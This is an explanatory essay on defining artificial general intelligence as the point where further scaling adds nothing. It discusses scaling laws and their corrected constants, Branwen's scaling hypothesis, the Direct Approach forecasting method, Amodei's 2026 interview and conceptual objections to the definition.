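# Defining artificial general intelligence as the point where scaling has nothing left to add

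## What AGI, scaling and saturation mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence with broad cognitive ability at the level of a person. For most of the field's history, an AI program did one thing, such as playing chess or reading postcodes. An AGI would be able to do the whole range of mental work, from filling in tax returns to proving theorems. The leading AI companies aim to build it, but they and their critics disagree about what would count as AGI. The disagreement affects contracts, forecasts and judgements of how far current systems are from AGI.

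One proposal defines AGI in terms of scaling, which means improving AI models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Under this proposal, a model is an AGI once it does every cognitive task so quickly, reliably and cheaply that a larger model would do none of them better. We can call this the "saturation definition". Several people have each written down a piece of it, mostly for other purposes, but none of them is responsible for the whole definition.

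### From a book title to a finishing line

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did much to spread the name, and explained its origin in a blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011). Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about powerful, broadly capable AI, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. The main rival was "strong AI", which Goertzel disliked partly because it implied that existing systems were weak, and he thought that was an odd way to describe the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine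 which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

The new name distinguished AGI from narrow systems but did not mark an end point. The essay *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term's meanings, reproduces Goertzel's early description of AGI systems as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solving a variety of complex problems, and learning to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. A system can have each of these qualities to a greater or lesser degree. In his 2011 post, Goertzel added that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, because every system is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

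AGI acquired a maximum when people began to measure it by jobs. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could perform acceptably, which cannot exceed one. OpenAI's mission statement describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to press reports cited in *agi (disambiguation)*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft set the threshold at systems able to generate $100 billion in profits, and reaching it would end Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology. The essay argues that definitions gradually shifted towards what companies can measure and achieve, and away from self-understanding and the capacity to take on any new task. Its examples are one writer's selection, but the contract shows why definitions might shift this way. Once money depends on AGI, someone has to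 be able to declare that it has arrived, so the term can no longer just name a research direction.

### Earlier wordings of the parts

Speed is the oldest part of the saturation definition. In 1947, Alan Turing described machines that could do any job of a "human computer" (then a person who calculated for a living) in one ten-thousandth of the time.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a forecasting report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, includes both cost and near-complete coverage of cognitive tasks in its definition of AGI. Davidson took AGI to be one or more computer programs able to do "virtually any cognitive task as well as any human", at a price no higher than the human's. "Any human" most naturally means the best person at each task. Because Davidson wrote "program(s)", a large collection of specialised programs could qualify together. The saturation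 definition is narrower in this respect because it concerns a single model.

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, has used a stricter definition for what it calls high-level machine intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The group's earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same sentence. Davidson's definition allowed machines to merely match humans on quality and cost, but this one requires them to be both better and cheaper. It also lacks the qualifier "virtually" and is not restricted to cognitive tasks. The 2024 survey softens the definition by telling respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on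 a jury, and to consider whether the machines would be feasible, regardless of how quickly they would be adopted.

Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. The researchers who answered placed this about seventy years later than high-level machine intelligence, although the two seem almost the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest, among other things, that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but forget it when they think of tasks, or that considering particular jobs one at a time changes people's expectations. Experts do not seem to mean anything consistent by "every task", and any definition that relies on those words has the same problem. A looser definition avoids some of this problem, such as the one in an older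 Oxford questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which required only that a machine carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have a fixed time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would beat experts at answering trivia questions or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would beat them at exams, legal opinions and most white-collar tasks. A one-month AGI would beat them at founding a startup or making new scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI would beat them at basically everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into pieces. Measured time horizons similarly rate a model by the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

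The time limit in t-AGI applies only to the human expert, so it doesn't require the AI to be fast. When a commenter objected to a comparison along these lines, Ngo replied that the point was to compare what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. He also left aside how much computing power the AI spends on a task, expecting that a system able to do a task at all could almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computers. t-AGI therefore measures difficulty, and the saturation definition needs separate criteria for "quickly" and "cheaply".

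None of these definitions includes the word "reliability", though "better" presumably covers it, and none refers to larger models. Davidson, the AI Impacts surveys and Ngo all compare machines with people, and a system could pass every such comparison and still have much room to improve. Ngo expected this and extended his scale to "(t,n)-AGIs", which beat any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He wrote that by superintelligence he typically means a system that beats eight billion people working together for a year. So the idea that improvement runs out at AGI has to rest on something about scaling itself.

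### How scaling works

Developers can add computing power to a language model at three stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the model is in use, it can use extra computing power on a single answer, for instance by writing out long working first or by making several attempts and picking one. The best-known scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data, covers only pretraining.

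That formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this curve to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next.
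- $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in training.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the error that comes from the model's limited size. The constant $A$ sets how large this error is and the exponent $\alpha$ how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the error that comes from limited training data, with $B$ and $\beta$ in the same roles.
- $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large $N$ and $D$ become.

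Hoffmann and colleagues identify $E$ with the entropy of natural text. A sentence can usually continue in more than one way, so even an ideal predictor would often assign some probability to tokens that did not come next.

Their published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Chinchilla, which the same researchers built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model with these dimensions, the size term is 406.4 divided by about 4,870, or 0.083, and the data term is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.163. Adding both to the irreducible loss gives 1.94. If the model and its data were both ten times larger, the two terms would fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to 1.81. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so this increase requires a hundred times as much computing power.

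A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to a choice among about 6.9 equally likely tokens at each step, a loss of 1.81 to a choice among about 6.1, and the floor of 1.69 to a choice among 5.4. A hundredfold increase in computing power therefore removes about half of the error that scaling can remove, and by the same constants each further hundredfold increase removes about half of what is left. Getting within 0.01 of the floor would take five such increases from Chinchilla, or ten billion times its computing power. The curve never reaches the floor, so every increase in scale still reduces the loss slightly.

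The constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure, fitted the same formula to them and got noticeably different values: $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

They traced the discrepancy to two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their constants in the body of the paper, and their fitting procedure had stopped too early because it averaged errors over data points when it should have summed them. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the original team confirmed the early stopping. Here is the worked example under both sets of constants:

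| | Original, Chinchilla size | Original, ten times larger | Corrected, Chinchilla size | Corrected, ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The original and corrected constants give similar total losses, but at Chinchilla's size the original constants leave 0.25 for further scaling to remove, while the corrected ones leave only 0.16. Correcting the fitting procedure therefore eliminated more than a third of the apparent room for improvement. Researchers can't observe the irreducible loss directly, so they infer it from how the loss curve bends. Any estimate of how much scaling has left to add, even in this narrow sense, depends on that inferred value.

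The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula on a different collection of web pages, and the new constants implied an irreducible loss of about 1.87. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fit the original data well, but its predictions for bigger training runs got worse the more computing power those runs used relative to the fitted ones. The five steps of a hundredfold each to within 0.01 of the floor are therefore a property of the fitted curve and an unreliable guide to real models.

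People care about this abstract quantity because improvements in it have tended to come with improvements in things they can use. Chinchilla had the same training budget as an older DeepMind model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, as the scaling analysis had recommended. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it beat Gopher across a large range of tests. Its smaller size also made it cheaper to run, and developers have since trained models on even more data per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 training tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use train small models on far more data than that, accepting a less efficient training run in exchange for cheaper answers. The saturation definition counts speed and cost as well as quality,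 so "more scaling" cannot simply mean "a bigger model".

### Prediction error, test scores and tasks

Talk of saturation runs together three quantities that can level off at different times.

Prediction error levels off towards the irreducible loss. A model that reached this floor would be an ideal predictor of a particular body of text, including any errors and gaps its human writers left in it. The formula does not measure how much useful ability such a model would have. It also leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning or from extra computing power at answering time, so a model could stop improving at prediction and still improve at the tasks it is used for.

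A test score levels off at the test's maximum. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven percentage points above Gopher, and at that level the test clearly separated the two models. If two models score 98% and 99%, however, the gap may be due to a few ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key. Researchers call a test saturated when they can no longer use it to tell which model is better or by how much. Saturation happens because the test's range is limited. A model can reach the maximum score on an exam while its prediction error is still well above the floor and it still can't do many kinds of work that the exam didn't cover.

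The set of tasks that people want done would be saturated if a model did all of them as well as anyone could wish. The saturation definition depends on this sense of the word, which is by far the hardest to pin down because nobody has a complete list of those tasks, whereas a test has a fixed list of questions. About a year after Davidson's report, the blogger Bill Benzon quoted its wording in *A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022) and asked whether anybody could enumerate "any cognitive task" and, if not, how to work with the phrase.

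The list of tasks may also change. One reader of Ngo's post pointed out that an AI could do every current profession but be unable to learn new ones, in which case people would still have a place in the economy as new kinds of work appeared. Another reader had spent a month or two working out the design principles of an unusual laser sensor, after which he could answer questions about it almost immediately, using concepts he had built up that were nowhere on the internet. Ngo replied that the fair comparison is with the month of research, which his framework already counts as a one-month task. That seems right as a way of counting tasks, and it puts learning on the list. A model that could do everything on today's list but could not learn would fall short once a new task was added.

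### Two claims in one definition

With the third sense in hand, the saturation definition separates into a claim about a word and a claim about the world.

1. What AGI is: a model is an AGI if and only if it does every cognitive task that people want done, does each one quickly, reliably and cheaply, and would do none of them noticeably better after further scaling.
2. Where scaling leads: if developers keep adding computing power, data and parameters, in training and while models answer, they will eventually arrive at such a model.

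The word "noticeably" is there because the pretraining curve never goes completely flat. Somebody has to decide how small an improvement counts as none.

A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might accept the definition but think that scaling alone will never satisfy it. Someone else might expect scaling alone to produce AGI but reject the definition, because they think a system that matched the best human at every task would have been an AGI long before it stopped improving. Taken as a definition, the first claim is a proposal about how to use a term, to be judged by whether it picks out something worth naming, while the second is a prediction that could turn out to be false.

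Scaling could stop improving models before they become AGIs. Suppose that for years each larger model performs like the last, and none can complete a month-long project. This would be a plateau, a lasting halt in capability gains while important tasks remain beyond the models. Further scaling would add nothing, as the definition requires, but the models would not be AGIs because they could not do those tasks.

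## The case that scaling ends in AGI

The prediction that scaling leads to AGI rests on an argument that people have put together in stages since about 2020. At its strongest, it runs like this:

1. People write by drawing on what they know about language, the world and each other. To predict their text better, a model has to capture more of that knowledge and reasoning.
2. A model learns the easy patterns first. The errors it still makes therefore come from the hardest things people do when they write, and to remove those errors it has to acquire the corresponding abilities.
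3. Developers can also set a model tasks and reward it for success. The gains from this training grow with scale, as the gains from text did, and if the tasks are varied enough, the model also improves at tasks it never trained on.
4. As long as the model does some human task badly, further scaling still has an error or a failure to remove. Improvement on human tasks therefore ends only when no such task remains.

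The essayist Gwern Branwen set out steps 1 and 2 in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended step 3 in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Both expect scaling to bring models to human level. Step 4 goes further than either of them, because it also includes a claim about where improvement stops.

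### The errors that remain

Branwen was responding to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token of internet text. Branwen had expected the returns to scale to be falling by about 100 billion parameters, but they were not. He took this as support for the "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

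He expects text prediction to produce intelligence because of what a model learns as its error falls. He measures this error in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. He says his figures are illustrative, and they come from his experience with small models.

| Error (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet, so it guesses blindly |
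| About 5 | How often each letter and space occurs |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough about word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | What a person brings to the same prediction task |

The model's error falls quickly by the first few bits, because every character gives the model evidence about spelling. After that, even important abilities lower the error only slightly. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't understand pronouns will write "he" half the time, and any reader will notice. But "he" and "she" differ by one letter, so learning to choose the right pronoun lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits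 per character. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest". To eliminate these last bits of prediction error, a model would have to know that ice cream in a freezer stays frozen, follow the schemes of a dozen people at a dinner party, and see where an essay's argument is heading. He compares this with human decisions. Nearly everyone handles a mug or a staircase equally well, and people differ mostly in rare choices, where one bad decision in millions can put someone in prison. A small improvement in average performance can therefore matter a lot in practice if it comes from the rare cases.

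He then asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts every string of text as well as a person would. He adds that such a model could replace people in any job that consists of writing text. In a footnote, he guesses that GPT-3's prediction error is about twice a person's. He extends GPT-3's scaling curve, an extrapolation he calls irresponsible, and calculates that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020.

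Later evidence has weakened the comparison with people. Human prediction is hard to measure, and Claude Shannon's classic experiment, in which people guessed the next letter of a text, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, estimates that a token averages 4.5 characters of English. At that rate, Chinchilla's fitted loss of 1.94 is about 0.62 bits per character, which is better than Branwen's figure for people. This comparison is rough because the texts and the ways of splitting them into tokens differ. Liu also mentions a 2022 study that seems to show GPT-3 predicting text better than people do. Yet neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla could take over every writing job. People are poor at guessing the next word even of text they could easily have written, so a model can predict text better than they do and still write much worse.

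The argument therefore needs a more demanding target than human prediction. The natural choice is the irreducible loss, because a model that reached it would have captured everything the writers' knowledge and reasoning contributed to the text. This repairs step 1 but makes step 2 harder to defend. If the deepest abilities are in the last bits, they are also in the part of the curve where each improvement requires the most scaling. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* raises the extreme possibility that most of what people mean by "AGI" might depend on a difference in loss too small for researchers to distinguish from noise in their test data. Enthusiasts expected the next model to be noticeably smarter mainly because GPT-3 had been noticeably smarter than GPT-2, which is decent evidence about the next model but weak evidence about the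 end of the curve.

Branwen had doubts of this kind himself. The idea that prediction brings intelligence had always felt to him "too much like a magic trick". Getting intelligence this way might have required more text than exists or models larger than anyone could build. Models might also have kept memorising facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it showed an unplanned ability at a cost of a few million dollars.

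In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the bolder claim that next-token prediction could take models beyond human ability, even though they learn by imitating people. He argued that a user could ask a good enough model what a person of exceptional insight would do, and the model could predict this from what it had learned about real people, even if no such person had ever lived. He has since become more doubtful about how far scaling alone will go. A low loss on human text can't confirm his 2023 argument, because nobody has text by the imaginary person to compare with the model's predictions. The argument also works against step 4, because if prediction can take a model past the best human, there is no reason to expect improvement to stop at human level.

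### How long a model could pass for a person

Branwen could not say how low the error has to go. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), of the AI trends research group Epoch, proposed a way to calculate it, which became known as the Direct Approach. They replaced the question of how well a model predicts human text with the question of how long it can write before a judge realises it is not human.

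The main assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert judge cannot tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must be at least as good as scientists at writing them, because the judge would notice any weakness. The converse does not hold, since a program can play Go superbly in a style that no human would use.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the model's loss and subtract the irreducible loss. What remains is the excess loss, $r$. Under the assumption that the irreducible loss is the true randomness of human writing, $r$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of human writers, per token. (Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)
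2. Give a text to an ideal judge, who knows exactly how probable each token would be from a human and from the model. The judge starts at even odds.
3. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. If a token was twice as likely to come from the model, the odds that the model wrote the text double.
4. The judge stops at 9 to 1, which is 90% confidence.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, and on average each token moves the logarithm by about $r$ towards the right answer. The judge has to cover a distance of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, so the number of tokens needed is roughly

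$$k \approx \frac{\ln 9}{r}$$

With the original constants, a model of Chinchilla's size has an excess loss of 0.25, so the ideal judge would identify it after about nine tokens (2.2 divided by 0.25), or seven or eight words. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the excess loss falls to 0.12 and the judge needs about 18 tokens. Halving the excess loss doubles the length of text for which the model can pass.

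These are averages. Liu describes the judge's running total as a random walk with drift, so it can move in the wrong direction for a while and sometimes reaches the wrong threshold. Barnett and Besiroglu's fuller formula accounts for such mistakes and gives an average about a fifth lower. The drift for text written by the model also differs from $r$, but only slightly when the model is a good imitation.

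No real judge knows the exact probability that a person would begin a sentence with "Forty cats". Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide each of the judge's updates by a "slowdown" factor, $s$. A human judge with $s = 50$ learns a fiftieth as much from each token and needs fifty times as many. It comes to the same thing to suppose that the judge notices only a fiftieth of the available evidence. The formula becomes

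$$k \approx \frac{s \ln 9}{r}$$

Nobody had measured $s$ when they wrote, and they proposed an experiment to do it. In the meantime they used a wide range of guesses, with 70% of the probability between about 10 and 290 and a midpoint of about 53. At the midpoint, a model of Chinchilla's size could pass as human for about 470 tokens, roughly the length of a short blog post.

Liu got a lower figure from an online game, "Human or Not?", in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. By Liu's count, players saw 30 to 50 tokens and guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time, which implies they gained 0.01 to 0.03 units of evidence per token. An ideal judge facing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, should have gained 0.14 per token. Dividing that by the players' rate gives a slowdown of 5 to 14. The figure is approximate because the game used several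 bots and Liu had a usable estimate of computing power only for GPT-4. It suggests that Barnett and Besiroglu's midpoint is too high, and so too favorable to the models, at least for conversation.

To forecast AGI from the scaling formula, someone has to choose how long a text the model must sustain. Barnett and Besiroglu, who were forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, put 70% of their probability between about 3,000 tokens, the length of a short scientific paper, and 142,000, the length of a book. Their midpoint was near 21,000. The formula then gives the computing power needed for the chosen length. Each doubling of the length takes about 90 times as much computing power with the original constants, and about 50 times as much with the corrected ones.

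| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss at Chinchilla's size | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 9 | 14 |
| Excess loss with model and data ten times larger | 0.12 | 0.069 |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 18 | 32 |
| Training operations needed to pass for 21,000 tokens with a human judge ($s = 53$) | about $10^{34}$ | about $10^{32}$ |

Liu puts GPT-4's training at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The estimated requirement is millions of times that amount with the corrected constants and about a billion times with the original ones. Correcting the curve-fitting alone changes the answer by a factor of several hundred, so the estimate can't be relied on much. The guesses about length and slowdown add more uncertainty. Barnett and Besiroglu had to adjust their distribution because it was so wide that it gave noticeable probability to amounts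 of computing power that developers had already used without producing transformative AI.

Using the original constants, Liu calculated that training a scaled-up GPT to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of world economic output, and concluded that the first AGI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. This doesn't refute Barnett and Besiroglu, who presented their figure as an upper bound. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the method, described the result as a conditional forecast of the most computing power that transformative AI would need, because a model could be transformative long before it was indistinguishable from people. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined the bound with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. The resulting forecast was that, if those trends continued, AI with dramatic effects on science and growth would probably arrive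 within several decades, though Epoch cautioned that this was not its authors' overall view.

The Direct Approach supports only part of what the saturation definition needs. It explains how a model could become as good as people without reaching the irreducible loss, which would take infinite computing power. But a model whose text passes as human for 21,000 tokens still has some excess loss, and a larger model would pass for longer, so on this account scaling continues to improve models after they reach human competence. The method also doesn't directly cover the best people. A model whose output is indistinguishable from ordinary web pages is as competent as the people who write them. To estimate the computing power needed to match scientists, the method would need a scaling law fitted to scientists' work.

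### From text to tasks

Since then, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which the scaling laws for text do not cover. Patel raised this problem with Amodei, saying that pretraining had public trends spanning many orders of magnitude, but that reinforcement learning had "no publicly known scaling law" and it was unclear what the training was meant to teach.

Amodei replied that his view had not changed since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever new methods matter little compared with a few ingredients: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and techniques that keep the calculations numerically stable. Predicting text is one such objective, and earning a reward for reaching a goal is another. He said the second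 now behaves like the first. Other companies, he said, had published results for contest mathematics in which a model's score rose in proportion to the logarithm of its training time, so that each tenfold increase added about the same number of points, and Anthropic saw the same pattern on many kinds of tasks.

Amodei explained how reinforcement learning generalises to new tasks by comparing it with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, much of it fan fiction as he recalled, and did not generalise well to other writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the web and gained abilities that nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same transition, from mathematics contests to code and then to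 many other kinds of task, so developers don't need a training exercise for every skill, just as they never needed to show a model every possible sentence.

Patel was not convinced. He asked why companies were paying for exercises that teach models to use Slack or a web browser if models were about to learn as people do. He paraphrased the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying that something with the core of human learning would not need such exercises. Amodei conceded that there was a puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens and no human ever sees that many words. He suggested that training corresponds to something between human evolution and human learning, because a model starts from random numbers and a baby does not. Once trained, a model can learn quickly from its context, the text it can take into account at one time. A million tokens of context is as much as a person could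 read in days or weeks.

The evidence for step 3 is thinner than the evidence for scaling laws in pretraining. Hoffmann and colleagues published their formula and constants, which let other researchers find the mistakes. Amodei's claim about a wide variety of tasks rests on internal results from Anthropic, the company he runs, which sells the models. The published curves for contest mathematics show test scores, which can't exceed 100% even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

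### What "the end of the exponential" means

The interview's title sounds like a statement of the saturation definition. It could mean that models are about to reach expert level or that their progress is about to slow down, and people who summarise the interview have interpreted the title differently.

Amodei did not define the phrase when he introduced it, but the context strongly supports the first reading. He had just described models progressing from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, then beginning to do PhD-level and professional work, and already going beyond that in code. He said he was most surprised by how few people recognised "how close we are to the end of the exponential". When Patel asked why he thought the goal was one year away and not ten, Amodei gave odds on what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic describes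 this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use any interface available to a person doing digital work. He put the chance of it within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. He also said that it did not exist yet and that "I don't believe we're basically at AGI".

He did expect some things to level off, mostly financial ones. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, and he said this could not continue forever because the economy is only so large. He expected spending on training to flatten too, because the industry's computing power was growing about threefold a year, while even an economy transformed by AI might grow by 10% to 20%. At some point companies would spend roughly the same on each new model as on the last, but he expected better algorithms to keep improving the models after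 that. He also thought AI was beginning to speed up AI research, by perhaps 15% to 20%, up from 5% six months earlier.

So Amodei's "end" means completion at expert level. He also describes a separate slowdown in spending, which would happen because money runs out and would not show that a larger model had nothing left to add. He treats the returns to scale as diminishing throughout, since the same improvement costs more each time, but they never reach zero in this reasoning.

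Two of his remarks come closer to the saturation definition. In the first, he said chatbots were already reaching the point where making them smarter "doesn't really help the average consumer that much", but he insisted that this was a limit of the product and that better models would still matter elsewhere in the economy. This is saturation for a single use, and it shows how the idea could make sense for all uses. In the second, he applied the reasoning of step 4 to software engineering. He laid out a sequence of milestones in which models write 90% of the code, then all of it, then do 90% of the whole job, then 100%. He said new tasks will appear for engineers, and "eventually those get done as well".

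### Premises the steps still need

For scaling to end in AGI, low prediction error must bring competence at an affordable cost. Steps 1 and 2 make it plausible that an ideal predictor of human text would be highly capable, but they do not establish how capable an affordable predictor would be. GPT-3 and its successors are the main evidence that useful abilities appear early on the scaling curve. Whether all useful abilities do is an open question. On the Direct Approach's own figures, testing this by imitating text alone would be prohibitively expensive.

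Training also has to cover the tasks that matter, either directly or by generalisation. Amodei's remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of CRISPR gene editing, or writing a novel. A program can test whether code runs, but no quick test exists for these tasks. He said models already generalise substantially from checkable work to the rest, and he was almost certain this would be enough. If it is not, models will master the tasks that can be scored reliably but stay weaker at the others.

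Patel gave a more ordinary example, his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He had no comparable way to help a model get better at picking clips, a job at which he rated models seven out of ten. Amodei expected a future model to do the editor's job by reading old interviews and the history of edits, much as coding models read a codebase. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete written record, and few other jobs have one. Step 3 holds only if such records exist for most work or models learn to do without them. Amodei thought models might not need continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job, and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two anyway.

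This case requires scaling to keep improving models until there are no tasks left for them to improve on. The fitted curves cover only the range that researchers have tested, and Amodei forecasts that spending will level off for economic reasons. If spending levelled off while models still did important work badly, further progress would depend on better algorithms, and scaling would have ended before reaching AGI.

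Finally, step 4 assumes that each human task has a best possible performance, or at least a level above which nobody would notice an improvement. This is plausible for adding a column of figures, but a model could outperform every human expert at proving theorems or designing drugs and still have room to improve.

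## Problems with the definition itself

The saturation definition joins a level of ability to the shape of a curve, and a model can have one without the other.

### A level of ability and a flat curve

A model may or may not do every human task, and further scaling may or may not improve it. That makes four cases:

| | Further scaling would still help | Further scaling would add nothing noticeable |
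|---|---|---|
| Some human tasks remain undone | Ordinary progress | A plateau |
| The model does every human task | Growth beyond human ability | Saturation, the only case that the definition counts as AGI |

All four are possible. Amodei described ordinary progress in early 2026, when he said that AGI had not arrived and that better models would still matter. A plateau would follow if some important task needed something scaling cannot supply. One reader of *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 blog post, thought that continual learning depends on how language models are designed, not on their size, and so scaling could not supply it.

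Games illustrate the other two cases on a small scale. In noughts and crosses, a program can work out perfect play, and after that a faster computer adds nothing. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have kept getting stronger since. Anyone who had defined mastery of chess as the point where programs stop improving would still have been waiting for it long after the best human players had no chance of beating them.

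The saturation definition covers every task, so a single task like chess, where scaling keeps improving performance, is enough to stop a model from qualifying, however far ahead of people it is. Drug design is probably such a task.

A defender could reply that people also want things done that nobody can do yet, such as curing dementia or settling open problems in mathematics. If those count as tasks, growth beyond human ability is no longer a separate case, because any noticeable improvement shows that the model was not yet doing some task as well as people wanted. This makes the definition coherent, but it moves AGI far above human level, which is not what most people use the word for. A system could beat eight billion people working together for a year, which is roughly what Ngo means by superintelligence, and still not be an AGI.

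The flat curve would also be hard to observe. The definition concerns what *would* happen if developers scaled further, so the only direct test is to build a larger model and find that it does no better. Amodei expects spending to level off. If developers stopped scaling because spending could not keep growing, performance might level off too, even though a larger model would have done better. A modest increase in scale would not settle the matter. On the pretraining curve, it takes about a hundredfold increase in computing power to halve the removable error, so a model twice the size might seem no better.

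### If AGI is wherever scaling stops

The definition is easy to shorten to "AGI is wherever scaling stops", but this makes the prediction that scaling leads to AGI empty. Under this version, if GPT-3 had been the last language model to improve on its predecessor, it would have been an AGI and the prediction would have come true. The same would hold at any other stopping point, so the prediction gives no information about what the final model could do.

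The obvious reply is to restore the requirement that AGI also be able to do every cognitive task. Scaling could then stop adding anything before a model met that requirement, in which case the prediction would be false. This answers the objection, provided that people settle what counts as a task and what counts as scaling before they see the result, since both have shifted in the past.

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described how such lists shrank. As machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person could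 do at a computer with an internet connection. There are good reasons to treat physical skill separately, but if people remove tasks from the list whenever machines do them badly, machines will eventually complete the list without having become general.

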